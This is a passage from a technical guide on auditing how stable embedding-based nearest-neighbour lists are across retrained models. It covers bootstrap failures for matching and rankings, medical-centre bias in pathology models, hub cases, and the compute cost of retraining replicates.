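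Bayesian versions of word2vec also give each word a distribution instead of a single vector. *Bayesian Neural Word Embedding* (Barkan, 2016) used the variance of the dot product between two words to attach a confidence level to their similarity. Vallebueno and colleagues tried another Bayesian version on their historical corpus and could not train it properly. It scored 0.11 on a standard word analogy test, against 0.24 for existing embeddings of the same corpus, and the standard deviations for rare words barely changed from their initial values. An auditor who relies on such a model should check that its variances have responded to the data.

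### The bootstrap and nearest-neighbour matching

Even when all three premises about documents hold, the bootstrap can fail for a statistic that jumps, as neighbour-list membership does at rank k. Two results in statistics show how it can fail.

Abadie and Imbens (2008), in *On the Failure of the Bootstrap for Matching Estimators*, studied a method economists use to estimate the effect of a treatment such as job training. The method matches each trained person to the most similar untrained person, for instance by age, and averages the differences in their earnings. The same untrained person can be matched more than once. Researchers often bootstrapped this average to get a standard error. Abadie and Imbens proved that this standard error is in general wrong, even with one matching variable and an estimate that is otherwise well behaved.

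In a 2006 working paper with the same title, they calculated the error for a simple case. The matching variable is uniform between 0 and 1, the treatment has the same effect on everyone, and the untreated outcomes are random noise. Let α be the number of treated people divided by the number of untreated people. As the sample grows, the variance of the estimate, multiplied by the number of treated people, approaches

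1 + 1.5α

while the average bootstrap variance, multiplied by the same number, approaches

1 + 1.5α × 0.83 + 0.74

The bootstrap variance is 74% too high when treated people are very scarce, 19% too high when the groups are equal, and 17% too low when treated people far outnumber the others. In simulations with 100 people in each group, nominal 90% intervals contained the true effect about 93% of the time, a modest error that a larger sample does not remove.

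A bootstrap sample changes the set of available matches. Each one omits about 37% of the untreated people, however large the original sample is, so many treated people lose their closest match and are matched to someone else. It also contains exact copies of treated people, which are all matched to the same person. Neither happens in a fresh sample from the population.

Every replicate in the appeals procedure searches the same candidate pool, so this mechanism doesn't apply. It would apply if the auditor searched only the appeals in each bootstrap corpus. T would then be missing from the pool in 37% of the replicates, so its expected frequency could not exceed 0.63 even if it were almost identical to the query. An appeal drawn three times could also fill all three places on a list. Word embeddings are closer to this case, since a word absent from a corpus can't be a neighbour.

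Abadie and Imbens's result is a reason for caution about nearest neighbours in general, but it does not measure the error in a neighbour frequency. They studied the variance of an average effect, and their matching variable has fixed values, whereas retraining changes the distances between cases. In *Bootstrap inference of matching estimators for average treatment effects*, Otsu and Rai (2015) proposed a valid bootstrap for matching that resamples regression residuals, but a neighbour list has no obvious equivalent of those residuals.

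### Near ties at the cutoff

The second result is closer to an audit because it concerns ranks. In *Using the Bootstrap to Quantify the Authority of an Empirical Ranking*, Hall and Miller (2009) proved that when some items are tied or nearly tied, the standard bootstrap generally misestimates how an item's rank would vary from one real sample to another. Items are nearly tied if their true values differ by no more than about the typical error in their estimates.

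The problem is easiest to see with two cases that compete for the last place on a list. Suppose both would be equally similar to the query on average over all the corpora that the source could produce. Each should then win half the time. In the one corpus that the developer has, one case will be somewhat ahead by chance, and every bootstrap corpus starts from that lead. If the lead is Z standard errors, the share of bootstrap replicates in which that case wins is about

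Φ(Z)

with Φ as before. For a true tie, Z is itself a standard normal draw, which makes Φ(Z) equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1. One time in five, the bootstrap will award at least 90% of the wins to one of two cases that deserve half each. Adding replicates only measures the wrong share more precisely, and adding documents doesn't help if the tie is exact.

Hall and Miller give an example with five tied items. If one item's estimate is one standard error too high and the others are exact, its average bootstrap rank is 1.95 instead of 3, and the variance of its rank is 1.4 instead of 2. The bootstrap therefore misplaces the item and understates the uncertainty in its rank.

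In large samples, the bootstrap still correctly identifies which ranks an item could plausibly take, even when it gives them the wrong probabilities. This suggests that, in an audit, bootstrap replicates are better at showing which cases could appear on a list than how often each would appear. Hall and Miller (2010) add that ranks are especially uncertain when there are very many items to rank, as there usually are in a candidate pool.

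### Smaller resamples and their cost

As a remedy, Hall and Miller propose drawing fewer observations than the original sample contains. This is the m-out-of-n bootstrap, where m is the number of observations drawn, not the number of replicates. Smaller samples vary more, so the chance lead in the original data matters less. For the two tied cases, the share of wins becomes Φ(Z√(m/n)).

Hall and Miller applied this to 75 secondary schools in New South Wales, ranked by the share of final exams in which students earned a credit. With the standard bootstrap, the 95% intervals for the schools' ranks averaged more than 14 places wide. When the samples contained 35.5% as many exams, the intervals were 58% wider on average, and the widest covered 81% of the possible ranks. At that sample size, the chance that one of two tied cases gets at least 90% of the wins falls from 20% to about 3%.

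Smaller samples also make real differences harder to detect. A case with a true lead of two standard errors should win about 98% of the time, but with samples of 35.5% it will typically win only about 88%. The theory therefore works best when every gap is either much larger or much smaller than the noise. Rettenmeier's similarities for "momentum" don't fit that pattern because they decline gradually down the list.

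The drawback is greater for retrained models. A smaller sample of exams gives a noisier estimate of the same credit rate, but 355 draws from the 1,000 appeals include only about 300 different ones, and a model trained on them may learn different similarities as well as noisier ones. The auditor would then be studying the neighbours of a weaker model.

Hall and Miller also warn about resampling whole observations when the ranked items come from the same data. In one study of 30 observations on 6,319 genes, this kept the genes' scores moving together and gave narrower intervals for their ranks than resampling each gene separately. Hall and Miller prefer separate resampling when the items are only weakly related. An auditor can't resample similarities separately with a retrained model, because each bootstrap corpus produces one model, which changes every similarity at once. Separate resampling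 might also be undesirable, since similarities to one query may be related for real reasons, including their shared dependence on the query's embedding.

### What carries over to retrained embeddings

Hall and Miller's objection doesn't affect seed frequencies. New seeds are real draws from the process the auditor is asking about, so two cases equally likely to make the list will each approach their correct frequency as replicates accumulate. The objection applies only when the auditor uses bootstrap corpora to learn about other documents.

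Even then, variation between seeds reduces the problem. The chance lead shared by all bootstrap replicates comes from the documents, while the differences between replicates come from both documents and seeds. If documents account for a share d of the total variance in the gap between two tied cases, the share of wins becomes Φ(Z√d). With the 86% from the crossed design, the probability of a misleading frequency of 0.9 or more for one of the cases is about 17% instead of 20%. If documents accounted for only 14%, it would be below 0.1%. An auditor who has separated the two variances can judge how serious the problem is likely to be.

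These calculations assume that the similarities are roughly normal and that bootstrap corpora reproduce their errors correctly, except that the bootstrap similarities are centred on the estimated values rather than the true ones. Hall and Miller assume this too, but their theorems don't establish it for a cosine between learned embeddings. It may not hold, because a bootstrap corpus has 37% fewer distinct documents, which may shift the average similarity. If T's mean similarity in the bootstrap replicates differs clearly from its mean in seed-only replicates on the full corpus, the bootstrap frequency is off-centre for a reason unrelated to ties.

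An auditor can avoid bootstrapping ranks by working with the similarities and deriving the ranks afterwards. *Statistical Uncertainty in the Ranking of Journals and Universities* describes confidence sets for ranks, either for one journal or for all journals at once. For T, an auditor could count the candidates whose similarity to the query is clearly higher than T's, allowing for the number of comparisons. If there are two, T can't rank better than third. Counting the candidates that are clearly lower gives T's worst possible rank. The range may be wide, and it still depends on correct standard errors for the differences in similarity.

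A developer with a large archive can test the bootstrap directly. Suppose the agency had 100,000 appeals. The developer could treat them as the population, draw 50 separate corpora of 1,000 appeals, train a model on each, and record how often T appears. The developer would then bootstrap a few of those corpora and compare the results with the frequency across all 50. If T appears on 25 of the 50 lists, but one corpus gives it a bootstrap frequency of 0.9 and another gives 0.2, the auditor will know that a single bootstrap frequency is a poor guide to how often T would appear with other appeals.

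## Recurring neighbours that mislead and unstable neighbours that matter

If the auditor has dealt with the sampling problems and knows that nearly every model trained by this recipe would list T, the frequency directly supports the conclusion that models trained this way represent T and the new appeal as similar. Concluding that the two appeals really are alike in their facts or legal issues requires further assumptions, which more replicates of the same kind can't test.

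### When recurrence is evidence of real similarity

The inference mainly assumes that different runs make different mistakes. It also assumes that real similarities show up in most runs, and that a case is on the list because of something particular to the query.

Suppose two past appeals really resemble the new one, and each has an 80% chance of appearing on a replicate's list of three. Unrelated appeals fill the other 1.4 places on average. If they are a new random selection in every run, practically none will appear on all five lists, so an appeal with a count of 5/5 is almost certainly a real match.

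Suppose that one unrelated appeal uses the same template as the new one, and every replicate lists it. A single list then contains on average 1.6 real matches, the template appeal and 0.4 other appeals, so 53% of its cases are real matches. Keeping only cases listed by all five replicates leaves the template appeal and an average of 0.66 real matches (2 × 0.8⁵). Over many such queries, requiring recurrence would lower the share of real matches to 40%, because the template appeal recurs more reliably than the real matches do.

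### Stable neighbours on two-dimensional maps

The best case for the inference comes from dimension reduction, which turns data with many measurements per item into a map, usually in two dimensions. Many maps can preserve the data about equally well. Sun, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *The Rashomon Effect for Visualizing High-Dimensional Data*, call the collection of good maps a Rashomon set and look for pairs of items that stay close on most of them.

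They start with each item's 50 nearest neighbours in the original data, then score each pair on every map:

score = d + λσ, if d ≤ M

score = m + λσ, otherwise

Here d is the pair's distance on the map, σ measures how much that distance varies between maps, and m is the pair's largest distance on any map. M is the median distance over all candidate pairs and maps, and λ sets the penalty for variation. A low score means the pair is consistently close. Sun and colleagues average the scores over the maps, keep the neighbours with the lowest averages (ten per item for one of their methods), and draw a new map from this shorter list.

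Their theorem compares two candidate neighbours, a and b, of the same item. Let Z be a's score minus b's on one map, with mean Δ and variance V, and let Δ̂ be the average of Z over T maps. With probability at least 1 − δ:

Δ ≤ Δ̂ + B ln(1/δ) / (3T) + √(2V ln(1/δ) / T)

B is a limit on the size of Z. If the right-hand side is negative, Sun and colleagues call a "strictly more trustworthy" than b. For example, if Z has a standard deviation of 0.1, B is 0.5 and δ is 0.05, then with five maps a's average score must be at least 0.21 lower than b's to qualify, but with 50 maps it needs to be only 0.045 lower.

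The theorem assumes that the maps are independent draws from one distribution of good maps. It also treats σ, m and M as known constants, but in practice they are estimates from a separate set of calibration maps, and the bound doesn't account for the error in those estimates. More importantly, "trustworthy" here means only having a lower expected score. The theorem shows that a pair that looks stable on enough maps is probably stable, but it doesn't show that the pair is truly similar.

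For each task, Sun and colleagues made 235 maps (five seeds at each of 47 settings) and discarded those that were clearly worse at preserving the data. They tested the refined maps on images and single-cell data with known classes. On handwritten digits, the procedure dropped pairs of different digits that were close in pixels, such as a 5 with a 3 and a 9 with a 7. In most comparisons, the refined maps separated the classes at least as well as the originals, and as few as five maps were enough for an improvement.

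Sun and colleagues show these gains in bar charts without listing values. The silhouette score, a measure of class separation, fell slightly for three of the five methods on images of clothing and on human brain cells. Some of their settings also used the class labels of 10% of the items to guide the maps. If those maps contributed to the refined neighbour lists, part of the gain could come from the same labels later used to measure it.

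An auditor could score cosine distances between appeals in the same way, and penalising variation would usefully supplement a simple count. But dimension reduction works on fixed data, which supply the candidate neighbours and a standard for judging each map. Retrained models have no such reference because each learns its own space, so the auditor has to add one, for example by asking caseworkers to rate how similar pairs of appeals are. The pairs should include recurring neighbours, unstable neighbours and randomly chosen appeals, and the raters shouldn't know which is which. If recurring neighbours are rated no higher than unstable ones, recurrence isn't tracking similarity as caseworkers judge it.

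### A stable method with the wrong answer

Models retrained with the same recipe share its flaws. In *Are Word Embedding Methods Stable and Should We Care About It?*, Borah, Barman and Awekar (2021) trained word2vec, GloVe and fastText with different seeds and compared each word's nearest neighbours across runs. FastText was the most stable, with an overlap of around 0.90 between runs, while the other two stayed below 0.60 even after 30 passes through the text.

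They then ran eight tests of the associations between groups of words. One test measures whether words for mental illness lie closer to "temporary" words, and words for physical illness closer to "permanent" ones. A positive score means that they do, and experiments with human subjects gave 1.01. Over three runs, GloVe scored between 1.34 and 1.43, and word2vec between 1.2 and 1.4. FastText scored between −0.94 and −0.93, so its results were the most consistent of the three but showed the opposite association.

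Borah and colleagues blame their relatively small corpus for results that don't match the published values. But all three methods used the same Wikipedia sample, so its size alone can't explain why only fastText reversed the sign. More fastText runs would presumably have given about −0.94 again, whereas comparing fastText with GloVe and word2vec exposed the discrepancy. An auditor who has the compute for extra models should therefore consider training a few with a different method.

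### A cue that every model learns

A different training recipe may not help when the misleading cue is in the data. Pathology models turn images of tissue into embeddings that other programs can use for diagnosis. Laboratories stain tissue differently and scan it with different equipment, so each image carries traces of where it came from. To measure the effect of these traces, de Jong, Marcus and Teuwen (2025), in *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences*, used ten publicly available models to embed 2,000 image patches covering five cancer types and five medical centres.

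One study found each patch's 50 nearest neighbours by cosine similarity, then divided the total number with the same cancer type by the total number from the same centre. The ratio was 0.74 for the model Phikon-v2 and 0.93 for UNI2-h. Only Virchow2 exceeded 1, at 1.2, so in the other nine models neighbours shared the patch's centre more often than its cancer type. When Phikon-v2's neighbours pointed to the wrong cancer type, the closest misleading neighbour came from the patch's own centre more than 95% of the time, against 20% expected by chance.

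These ten models differ from one another far more than replicates of one recipe do. De Jong and colleagues did not check whether the models listed the same patches as neighbours, but all ten strongly encoded the medical centre. Retraining one of them with new seeds would almost certainly preserve that signal, and a bootstrap corpus drawn from the same hospitals would also contain it.

Their ratio has a weakness, because a neighbour that shares both the cancer type and the centre counts on both sides. *A Distributional Robustness Margin For Pathology Foundation Models* (2026) uses a later version, called the robustness index, which counts only the neighbours that tell the two influences apart:

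robustness index = SO / (SO + OS)

SO is the number of neighbours with the same class from another centre, and OS is the number with another class from the same centre. Suppose that four of ten neighbours match the query on both cancer type and centre, three only on cancer type, two only on centre, and one on neither. The original ratio is then 7/6, or 1.17, and the later index is 3/5, or 0.60. *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (2025) cites a study of 20 pathology models by Kömen and colleagues, in which scores ranged from 0.463 to 0.877.

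The auditor of the appeals could use legal issue as the class and law firm as the centre, then compute the index separately for neighbours that recur in nearly every replicate and those that appear only occasionally. A lower score for the recurring neighbours would mean that recurrence favours the firm's style over the legal issue.

### Removing the suspected cue

Once the index shows that a cue matters, removing the cue shows how much of the similarity depends on it. *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* (2026) reports such an experiment on seven pathology models. The training images showed the same tissue under many combinations of stain and scanner. Fine-tuning pulled together embeddings of the same spot under two different combinations and pushed away embeddings of other spots under the same combination, so a model could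 not find the right match by recognising the stain or scanner.

The robustness index rose for every model, from a range of 0.470–0.861 before fine-tuning to 0.836–0.909 after it. These gains may be slightly overstated, because the researchers also used the index to choose which version of each model to keep. Accuracy at predicting the class from nearest neighbours changed by no more than 0.005 on average, so the models lost little useful information when fine-tuning reduced their reliance on the cue. The index also varied little across three fine-tuning runs per model. For Phikon-v2, it rose from 0.470 before fine-tuning to 0.836 after it, with a standard deviation of about 0.007 across the runs. A low index is therefore unlikely to be due to the choice of seed.

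Shared boilerplate in the appeals is easier to remove. The replicates already exist, so the auditor can delete the template from the new appeal and from T, embed both again, and recompute the similarity. Shortening any text changes its embedding, so the auditor should also test the effect of deleting an equally long passage of ordinary text from each. If removing the template lowers T's average cosine from 0.82 to 0.55, but removing ordinary text lowers it only to 0.79, the template accounts for most of the similarity. The auditor can also paste the template into unrelated appeals and check whether they rank higher as neighbours.

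This test shows how the existing replicates respond to the template. A model trained on appeals without templates might learn other similarities, but checking this would require retraining. If T drops off the list, it is a poor precedent for the new appeal. The original result is still worth reporting, since an agency would want to know that its model treats two appeals as alike because the same firm wrote them.

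### Cases that are close to almost everything

A hub is a case that appears in the neighbour lists of very many queries. Consider three appeals with the embeddings (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), and a fourth, H, with (1, 1, 1). The first three have a cosine of 0 with one another but 0.58 with H, so H is the nearest neighbour of all three. A short decision written in general terms might have a position like H's in every replicate and so get a frequency of 1 for many different queries.

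The simplest check is to count how many lists each case appears on. If each of the 1,000 appeals is used as the query once, the lists of three have 3,000 places, so an appeal appears on three lists on average. If H appears on 400, its presence on the new appeal's list gives little information about the new appeal. H's baseline frequency is then about 0.4, not the 0.003 expected from random lists. The auditor should repeat the count in each replicate, because a case that is a hub in only one run will have a low neighbour frequency anyway.

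Subtracting the average embedding from every embedding before computing the cosines can also help. In the example, the average is (0.5, 0.5, 0.5), and after subtraction every pair among the four appeals has a cosine of −0.33, so H loses its advantage. However, the adjusted lists no longer measure closeness in the model's own space, and the average may contain information that the model uses. An auditor who does this should report both sets of lists. H may also be a typical appeal that resembles many others, in which case it belongs on the lists, but its presence gives no specific information about the query.

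### Two real kinds of neighbour

A low frequency can be misleading too. *Training-Free Uncertainty Estimation for Embedding Models* (Park, Julistiono and colleagues, 2023) describes a picture of a fox that lies close to a dog in one run and close to a cat in another. The paper treats the inconsistency as a sign that the fox's embedding is unreliable. But a fox resembles both animals, and discarding both neighbours as unstable would lose two reasonable comparisons.

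Suppose the new appeal concerns both housing and disability. Ten of 20 replicates list the same three housing appeals, and the other ten list the same three disability appeals. All six have a frequency of 0.5, so a rule that keeps only appeals listed in more than half of the replicates drops them all.

The frequencies would be the same in a near tie, where six similar candidates compete for three places and each gets in half the time. The mean overlap would also be the same, 0.47, because the counts determine it. To tell the two situations apart, the auditor needs to look at which cases appear together. In the split, any two housing appeals appear together in ten replicates, and a housing appeal never appears with a disability appeal. In a near tie decided at random, any two of the six would appear together in about four replicates.

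Lengthening the list to six also helps. If all six appeals then appear in most replicates, the models all place both groups close to the query and differ only in which is closer. If the groups still alternate, the models have learned different similarities, so it is harder to describe any one of them by a consensus. A caseworker who reads the six files can judge whether both comparisons are useful.

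### Do unstable neighbours mean unstable decisions?

For the person who filed an appeal, a change in the neighbour list may matter less than a change in the decision. In *Understanding the Downstream Instability of Word Embeddings*, Leszczynski, May and colleagues (2020) studied how changes in word embeddings affect the predictions of models that use them. They trained embeddings on copies of Wikipedia collected about a year apart, trained pairs of models on the two sets for tasks such as judging whether a sentence is positive or negative, and counted how often the two models disagreed. In one case, adding 1% more data to the embeddings' training text changed 15% of the predictions on a sentiment task.

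They repeated this for embeddings of different lengths and numerical precision, and compared the disagreement with the share of each word's five nearest neighbours that had changed. The rank correlation was between 0.74 and 0.92 across three tasks and three embedding methods. This is strong evidence that settings with unstable neighbours also tend to produce unstable predictions, but it doesn't show that an individual case with unstable neighbours is more likely to get a different decision. Longer and more precise embeddings generally had more stable predictions, so much of the correlation could reflect differences in embedding size.

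Borah and colleagues found milder effects. Word groups they formed from shared neighbours kept a large majority of their links across ten runs. A part-of-speech tagger became more accurate when they averaged each word's vectors from more than seven runs, which they took as a sign that different runs contain complementary information. Neither result measures how often a decision about a particular case would change.

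Park and colleagues trained ten image models with different seeds, found each test image's 100 nearest neighbours among 5,000 reference images in each model, and measured how similar the ten lists were. They also trained simple classifiers on the embeddings and evaluated the combined predictions for each image using the Brier score, which penalises confident mistakes.

Images with more consistent neighbours tended to get better predictions. Kendall's τ, a rank correlation, was between 0.17 and 0.37 when the models and classifiers used the same image collection. Ignoring ties, this means that in a random pair of images, the one with more consistent neighbours also has the better prediction 59% to 68% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. When the classifiers used a different collection from the models, τ was between 0.01 and 0.16, which corresponds to 51% to 58%. The relationship is too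 weak for an auditor to infer from a neighbour list whether a particular decision is reliable.

Park and colleagues also prove a result that helps explain the connection. Suppose a reference case lies within a distance ε of the query in every run, and the final step of each model changes its output by at most L times the distance between two embeddings. If the outputs for the reference case have a standard deviation of σ across runs, then:

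standard deviation of the query's outputs ≤ √2 L ε + σ

With L = 1, ε = 0.1 and σ = 0.05, the limit is 0.19. The result concerns only agreement between runs, which can all agree on a wrong answer. It also depends on the neighbour's distance, not its rank. In the hospital study by Rigny and colleagues, the closest past patient had an average cosine of 0.724, which corresponds to a distance of 0.74 between unit-length embeddings. At that distance, the limit for L = 1 would exceed 1. The standard deviation of a probability can never exceed 0.5, so the limit would guarantee nothing, even for a neighbour that recurred in every run.

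A second theorem covers the opposite case, a query with no consistent neighbour. If the reference cases get consistent predictions, such a query must either lie far from all of them in every run or get inconsistent predictions itself. But the proof requires that distant embeddings always produce different outputs. Park and colleagues give linear classifiers as an example, yet a linear classifier with fewer outputs than inputs ignores some differences between embeddings. A classifier that separates animals from vehicles can label the fox correctly in every run, even if its neighbours are dogs in one run and cats in another.

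An auditor with replicates can check directly whether a decision is stable, rather than infer it from the neighbours, because each replicate of the sorting model can also produce a decision for the new appeal. The housing and disability neighbours might alternate while all 20 replicates recommend the same outcome. Another appeal might have the same three neighbours in every replicate but a score so close to the cutoff that half the replicates recommend approval and half refusal.

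## The cost of retraining and cheaper substitutes

Comparing decisions or neighbour lists across 20 replicates requires training 20 models. That might take a day for a small model, but it can cost millions of dollars for a large language model. Developers can get variation in several cheaper ways, but each leaves out something that full retraining would include.

### A worked budget

For m replicates:

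total cost = m × (T + E + S)

T is the compute needed to train one replicate, E is the compute needed to embed the query cases and the candidate pool with it, and S is the compute needed for its neighbour searches. All queries use the same replicates, so extra queries increase only E and S.

Suppose a large agency has a million past cases and 1,000 queries, and its developer trains 25 replicates:

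| | Static word embedding | Fine-tuned encoder | Large language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| One training (T) | 1 CPU-hour (assumed) | 20 GPU-hours | 72,300 GPU-hours |
| Embedding the cases (E) | 0.1 CPU-hour (assumed) | 2.8 GPU-hours (assumed) | 56 GPU-hours (assumed) |
| 1,000 searches (S) | Seconds (assumed) | Seconds (assumed) | Seconds (assumed) |
| 25 replicates | 28 CPU-hours | 570 GPU-hours | 1.8 million GPU-hours |
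| Price | Negligible | $800 to $1,000 | $2.5 to $3.2 million |

The encoder's training figure comes from *The MultiBERTs* (2021), in which Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues used 20 GPU-hours per pretrained model to fine-tune for coreference, the task of working out which words refer to the same thing. *Pythia* (2023) introduced a suite of language models trained on the same text, and reports 72,300 GPU-hours on Nvidia A100 processors for training the largest, which has 12 billion parameters. The embedding times assume 100 cases per second for the encoder and five for the language model. *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models* (2025) lists four cloud companies that charged between $1.39 and $1.79 per A100-hour in November 2025, and every GPU-hour in the table is priced at those rates.

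Training makes up 88% of the encoder's computation and 99.9% of the language model's. For the static embedding, the step that takes the most computation depends on the number of queries. If the auditor uses all million cases as queries, each replicate requires a trillion comparisons. At an assumed 100 billion operations per second and 300 numbers per vector, these take about 1.7 hours, longer than training.

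Retraining an encoder costs more if the developer also repeats its pretraining. *Skill over Scale* (2023) estimates that pretraining an encoder for software engineering costs $374 at base size and $1,600 at large size, so 25 base-sized replicates would cost about $9,400.

Training can take more compute than these estimates suggest. Training all the Pythia sizes once would have taken 136,070 GPU-hours, but the project used 544,280 because it trained every size on two versions of the data and then had to retrain both sets of models. *Curriculum Learning for LLM Pretraining* (2026) reports measured times 4% to 18% above Pythia's figures for four of the same sizes.

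### Paying for precision

The standard error of a neighbour frequency is proportional to 1/√m, where m is the number of runs, so halving it takes four times as many runs. Going from 25 runs to 100 raises the total cost of retraining to between $3,200 and $4,100 for the encoder and between $10 million and $13 million for the language model.

Studying one model more thoroughly can't replace the extra runs. *The FID Lottery* (2026) compared 25 retrainings of an image generator, using a standard score of how closely generated images resemble real ones. Retraining changed the score 3.2 times as much as drawing new images from the same model. Drawing ten times as many images from one model would reduce the sampling noise but not the differences between trainings. Similarly, an auditor who adds queries to a single model still can't measure how the results vary between trainings.

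A developer can, however, prepare the training data in one order and vary only the initial weights. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) estimated the standard deviation of a 300-million-parameter language model's final loss at 0.0082 when both the initial weights and the data order varied, 0.0076 when only the weights varied, and 0.0072 when only the order varied. Each estimate rests on five models, so the differences between the estimates are uncertain. *Physics of Language Models* (2025) found that the benchmark scores of 1.3-billion-parameter models still varied substantially when the data order was fixed. Both results fit Méroué and colleagues' finding that changing any one seed makes neighbour lists unstable. But fixing the order saves little, because the developer still has to train every model.

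### What each substitute leaves out

| Substitute | What varies | What stays fixed | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining an adapter or the last stage | New weights and the order of the fine-tuning data | The pretrained model | Variation from pretraining |
| Checkpoints from one run | The most recent training steps | Initial weights, earlier training, corpus | Most seed variation, and all variation in documents |
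| Analytic variance | Nothing; a formula supplies the spread | The trained model and its corpus | Whatever the formula treats as known |
| Smaller models | Seeds, documents or both | The recipe, apart from size | The effect of size on stability |
| Published retrained models | Usually seeds only | The publisher's corpus and recipe | Variation in documents, and anything specific to the audited recipe |

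### Retraining only part of the model

LoRA is a common way to fine-tune with less compute. It freezes a pretrained model and trains small additional matrices, called an adapter. In the LoRA setup described in *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), the seed changes the initial values of one of the adapter's matrices and the order of the training data. Even so, variation between training runs was about twice as large as the sampling variance that papers usually report.

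With adapters, accuracy can be stable across seeds while individual answers still change. In *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds*, Bui, Savova and Wang (2025) fine-tuned two language models with ten seeds each, updating all the weights of RoBERTa-large and using LoRA adapters for the larger Llama3.2-3B. On BoolQ, a yes-or-no question set, the standard deviation of accuracy was 7.35 points for RoBERTa and 1.62 for Llama. Yet two RoBERTa runs gave the same answer to 87% of the questions on average, and two Llama runs to only 81%. The models also differ in size and design, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of LoRA, but it does show that stable accuracy is poor evidence that individual answers are stable.

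A shared starting point also makes replicates more alike. In *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models*, Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo (2026) measured disagreement between models by how much pooling their predictions reduces the error. In one experiment, they trained several models from the same partly trained model, each with a different data order. The more training the models had shared, the less they disagreed. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues infer that sets of LoRA adapters on one pretrained model will also be less diverse than independently trained models.

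If the shared pretrained model already places T very close to the new appeal, every adapter replicate may list T, even though half of independently pretrained models would not. Adapter replicates therefore tend to give frequencies closer to 0 or 1 than the full recipe would. This is not an error if the recipe itself starts from one particular pretrained model, as in the hospital study, and the auditor asks only about repeating the fine-tuning. But if the developer retrained all the deployed model's weights, adapter replicates do not follow the developer's recipe.

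Retraining only the last stage is useless for a similarity audit if the auditor takes embeddings from a layer below that stage. The embeddings, and therefore the neighbour lists, are then identical in every replicate, so every frequency is 0 or 1, however unstable the full recipe is.

### Using one training run

Many training programs save checkpoints, which are copies of the model at successive points in training. Without further training, an auditor could build a neighbour list from each of the last 20 checkpoints and count how many of the lists include T.

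The best evidence for this shortcut comes from Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025), in *Signal and Noise*. They trained 20 language models with about a billion parameters each, ten with different initial weights and ten with different data orders. For each benchmark, they compared how much scores varied between these models with how much they varied between the final checkpoints of one run. Benchmarks with noisier final checkpoints also varied more between models, with an R² of 0.82 for initial weights and 0.86 for data order. Researchers can therefore use checkpoints from one run to find out which benchmarks are noisy, without training more models.

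A high R² doesn't mean that the two kinds of variation are equally large, and a benchmark score averages over many questions. Two checkpoints from one run also share nearly all their training. Comparing them may reveal swaps between candidates with almost equal similarities, but it is less likely to reveal that another run would have grouped the cases quite differently. For example, all the late checkpoints of one run might list the three housing appeals, while half of all new runs would list the three disability appeals.

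The spread between checkpoints also depends on the learning rate, which sets the size of the adjustments during training. In *PolyPythias*, van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025) retrained small language models with different seeds and found that their representations changed between checkpoints roughly in line with the learning rate. Developers usually lower this rate towards the end of training, so late checkpoints can look alike even when separate runs don't. Earlier checkpoints can overstate the differences between runs, because some of the variation between checkpoints is real learning when a measure is still improving (*Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, 2026).

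Analytic variance estimates such as GloVe-V's also need only one training run, but GloVe-V leaves out variation in documents and most of the variation between seeds. Comparable methods for neural networks approximate a range of plausible weights around the trained ones. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues expect these methods, like adapters, to understate disagreement because they stay close to one solution.

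*What Broke & Why* (2026), a practitioner's text on training language models, accepts single runs for some measurements but not for claims that a method is stable across runs. A formula or a set of checkpoints can support such a claim only after someone has compared it with actual retraining runs.

### Models that others have already retrained

Some research groups have published retrained models, so an auditor can study seed variation without training anything. The MultiBERTs are 25 versions of BERT-Base, each trained with different initial weights and data order. BERT-Base is a text encoder with 12 layers and embeddings of 768 numbers. The release also includes 28 earlier checkpoints for each of five runs.

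PolyPythias includes language models of five sizes (14, 31, 70, 160 and 410 million parameters), with ten seeds per size and 154 checkpoints per run. At 160 million parameters, three further runs vary only the data and another three vary only the initial weights, so an auditor can compare the two sources of variation. *Start Making Sense(s)* (2025) identified parts of a 14-million-parameter model that seemed to help with ambiguous words, then used the nine additional seeds to check whether similar parts arose in other runs.

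If an agency's encoder started from BERT-Base, its developer could fine-tune each of the 25 MultiBERTs on the appeals. This would take 500 GPU-hours, at 20 per model, and would capture variation from pretraining that fine-tuning a single pretrained model misses. Repeating the pretraining would take another 43,200 TPU-hours, at the 1,728 per run that Sellam and colleagues report.

These models do not exactly replicate the original BERT, because Sellam and colleagues lacked its exact training data and changed some settings. The original beat all 25 on a test of whether two questions mean the same thing, but did worse than the MultiBERTs on a test of answering questions about a passage. An agency whose encoder started from the original BERT should therefore expect some differences to come from the training data and settings rather than the seed.

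### Do small models stand in for large ones?

A developer who can't afford to retrain a 12-billion-parameter model might retrain one with 70 million parameters instead. By Pythia's figures, training the larger model once takes about as much compute as training the smaller one 140 times. The developer can vary both the seed and the training documents across the small replicates, but their neighbour lists show how stable the large model's lists are only if model size has little effect on stability.

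Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, tested how stability changes with size and during training. They used five seeds for each of the five PolyPythias sizes. At each of a series of checkpoints, they gave the models the same passages, covering 4,662 tokens, and compared the probabilities that the models assigned to each possible next token. Their measure was the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

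KL(p ‖ q) = Σ p(s) log(p(s) / q(s))

Here p(s) and q(s) are the probabilities that two models assign to token s. The divergence is 0 when the models agree completely. It is about 0.23, using natural logarithms, if one model assigns two possible tokens probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 and the other assigns them 0.6 and 0.4. Fehlauer and colleagues averaged the divergence over passages and pairs of seeds and defined convergence as the negative of that average, so higher convergence means closer agreement.

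They found four phases:

1. Until about step 16, all models give nearly equal probability to every token, and agreement hardly changes.
2. From about step 16 to step 256, agreement rises sharply as the models learn how common each token is, mostly regardless of context.
3. From about step 256 to step 2,000, agreement falls sharply as the models begin to use context, each in its own way.
4. From about step 2,000 until the end of training, agreement slowly recovers in the larger models. The recovery begins at about the time that the models form induction heads, components that help them use patterns from earlier in the text.

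The models' predictions improved throughout, including in the third phase. Models can therefore become more accurate while growing less alike, so a developer can't infer from falling error that replicates are converging.

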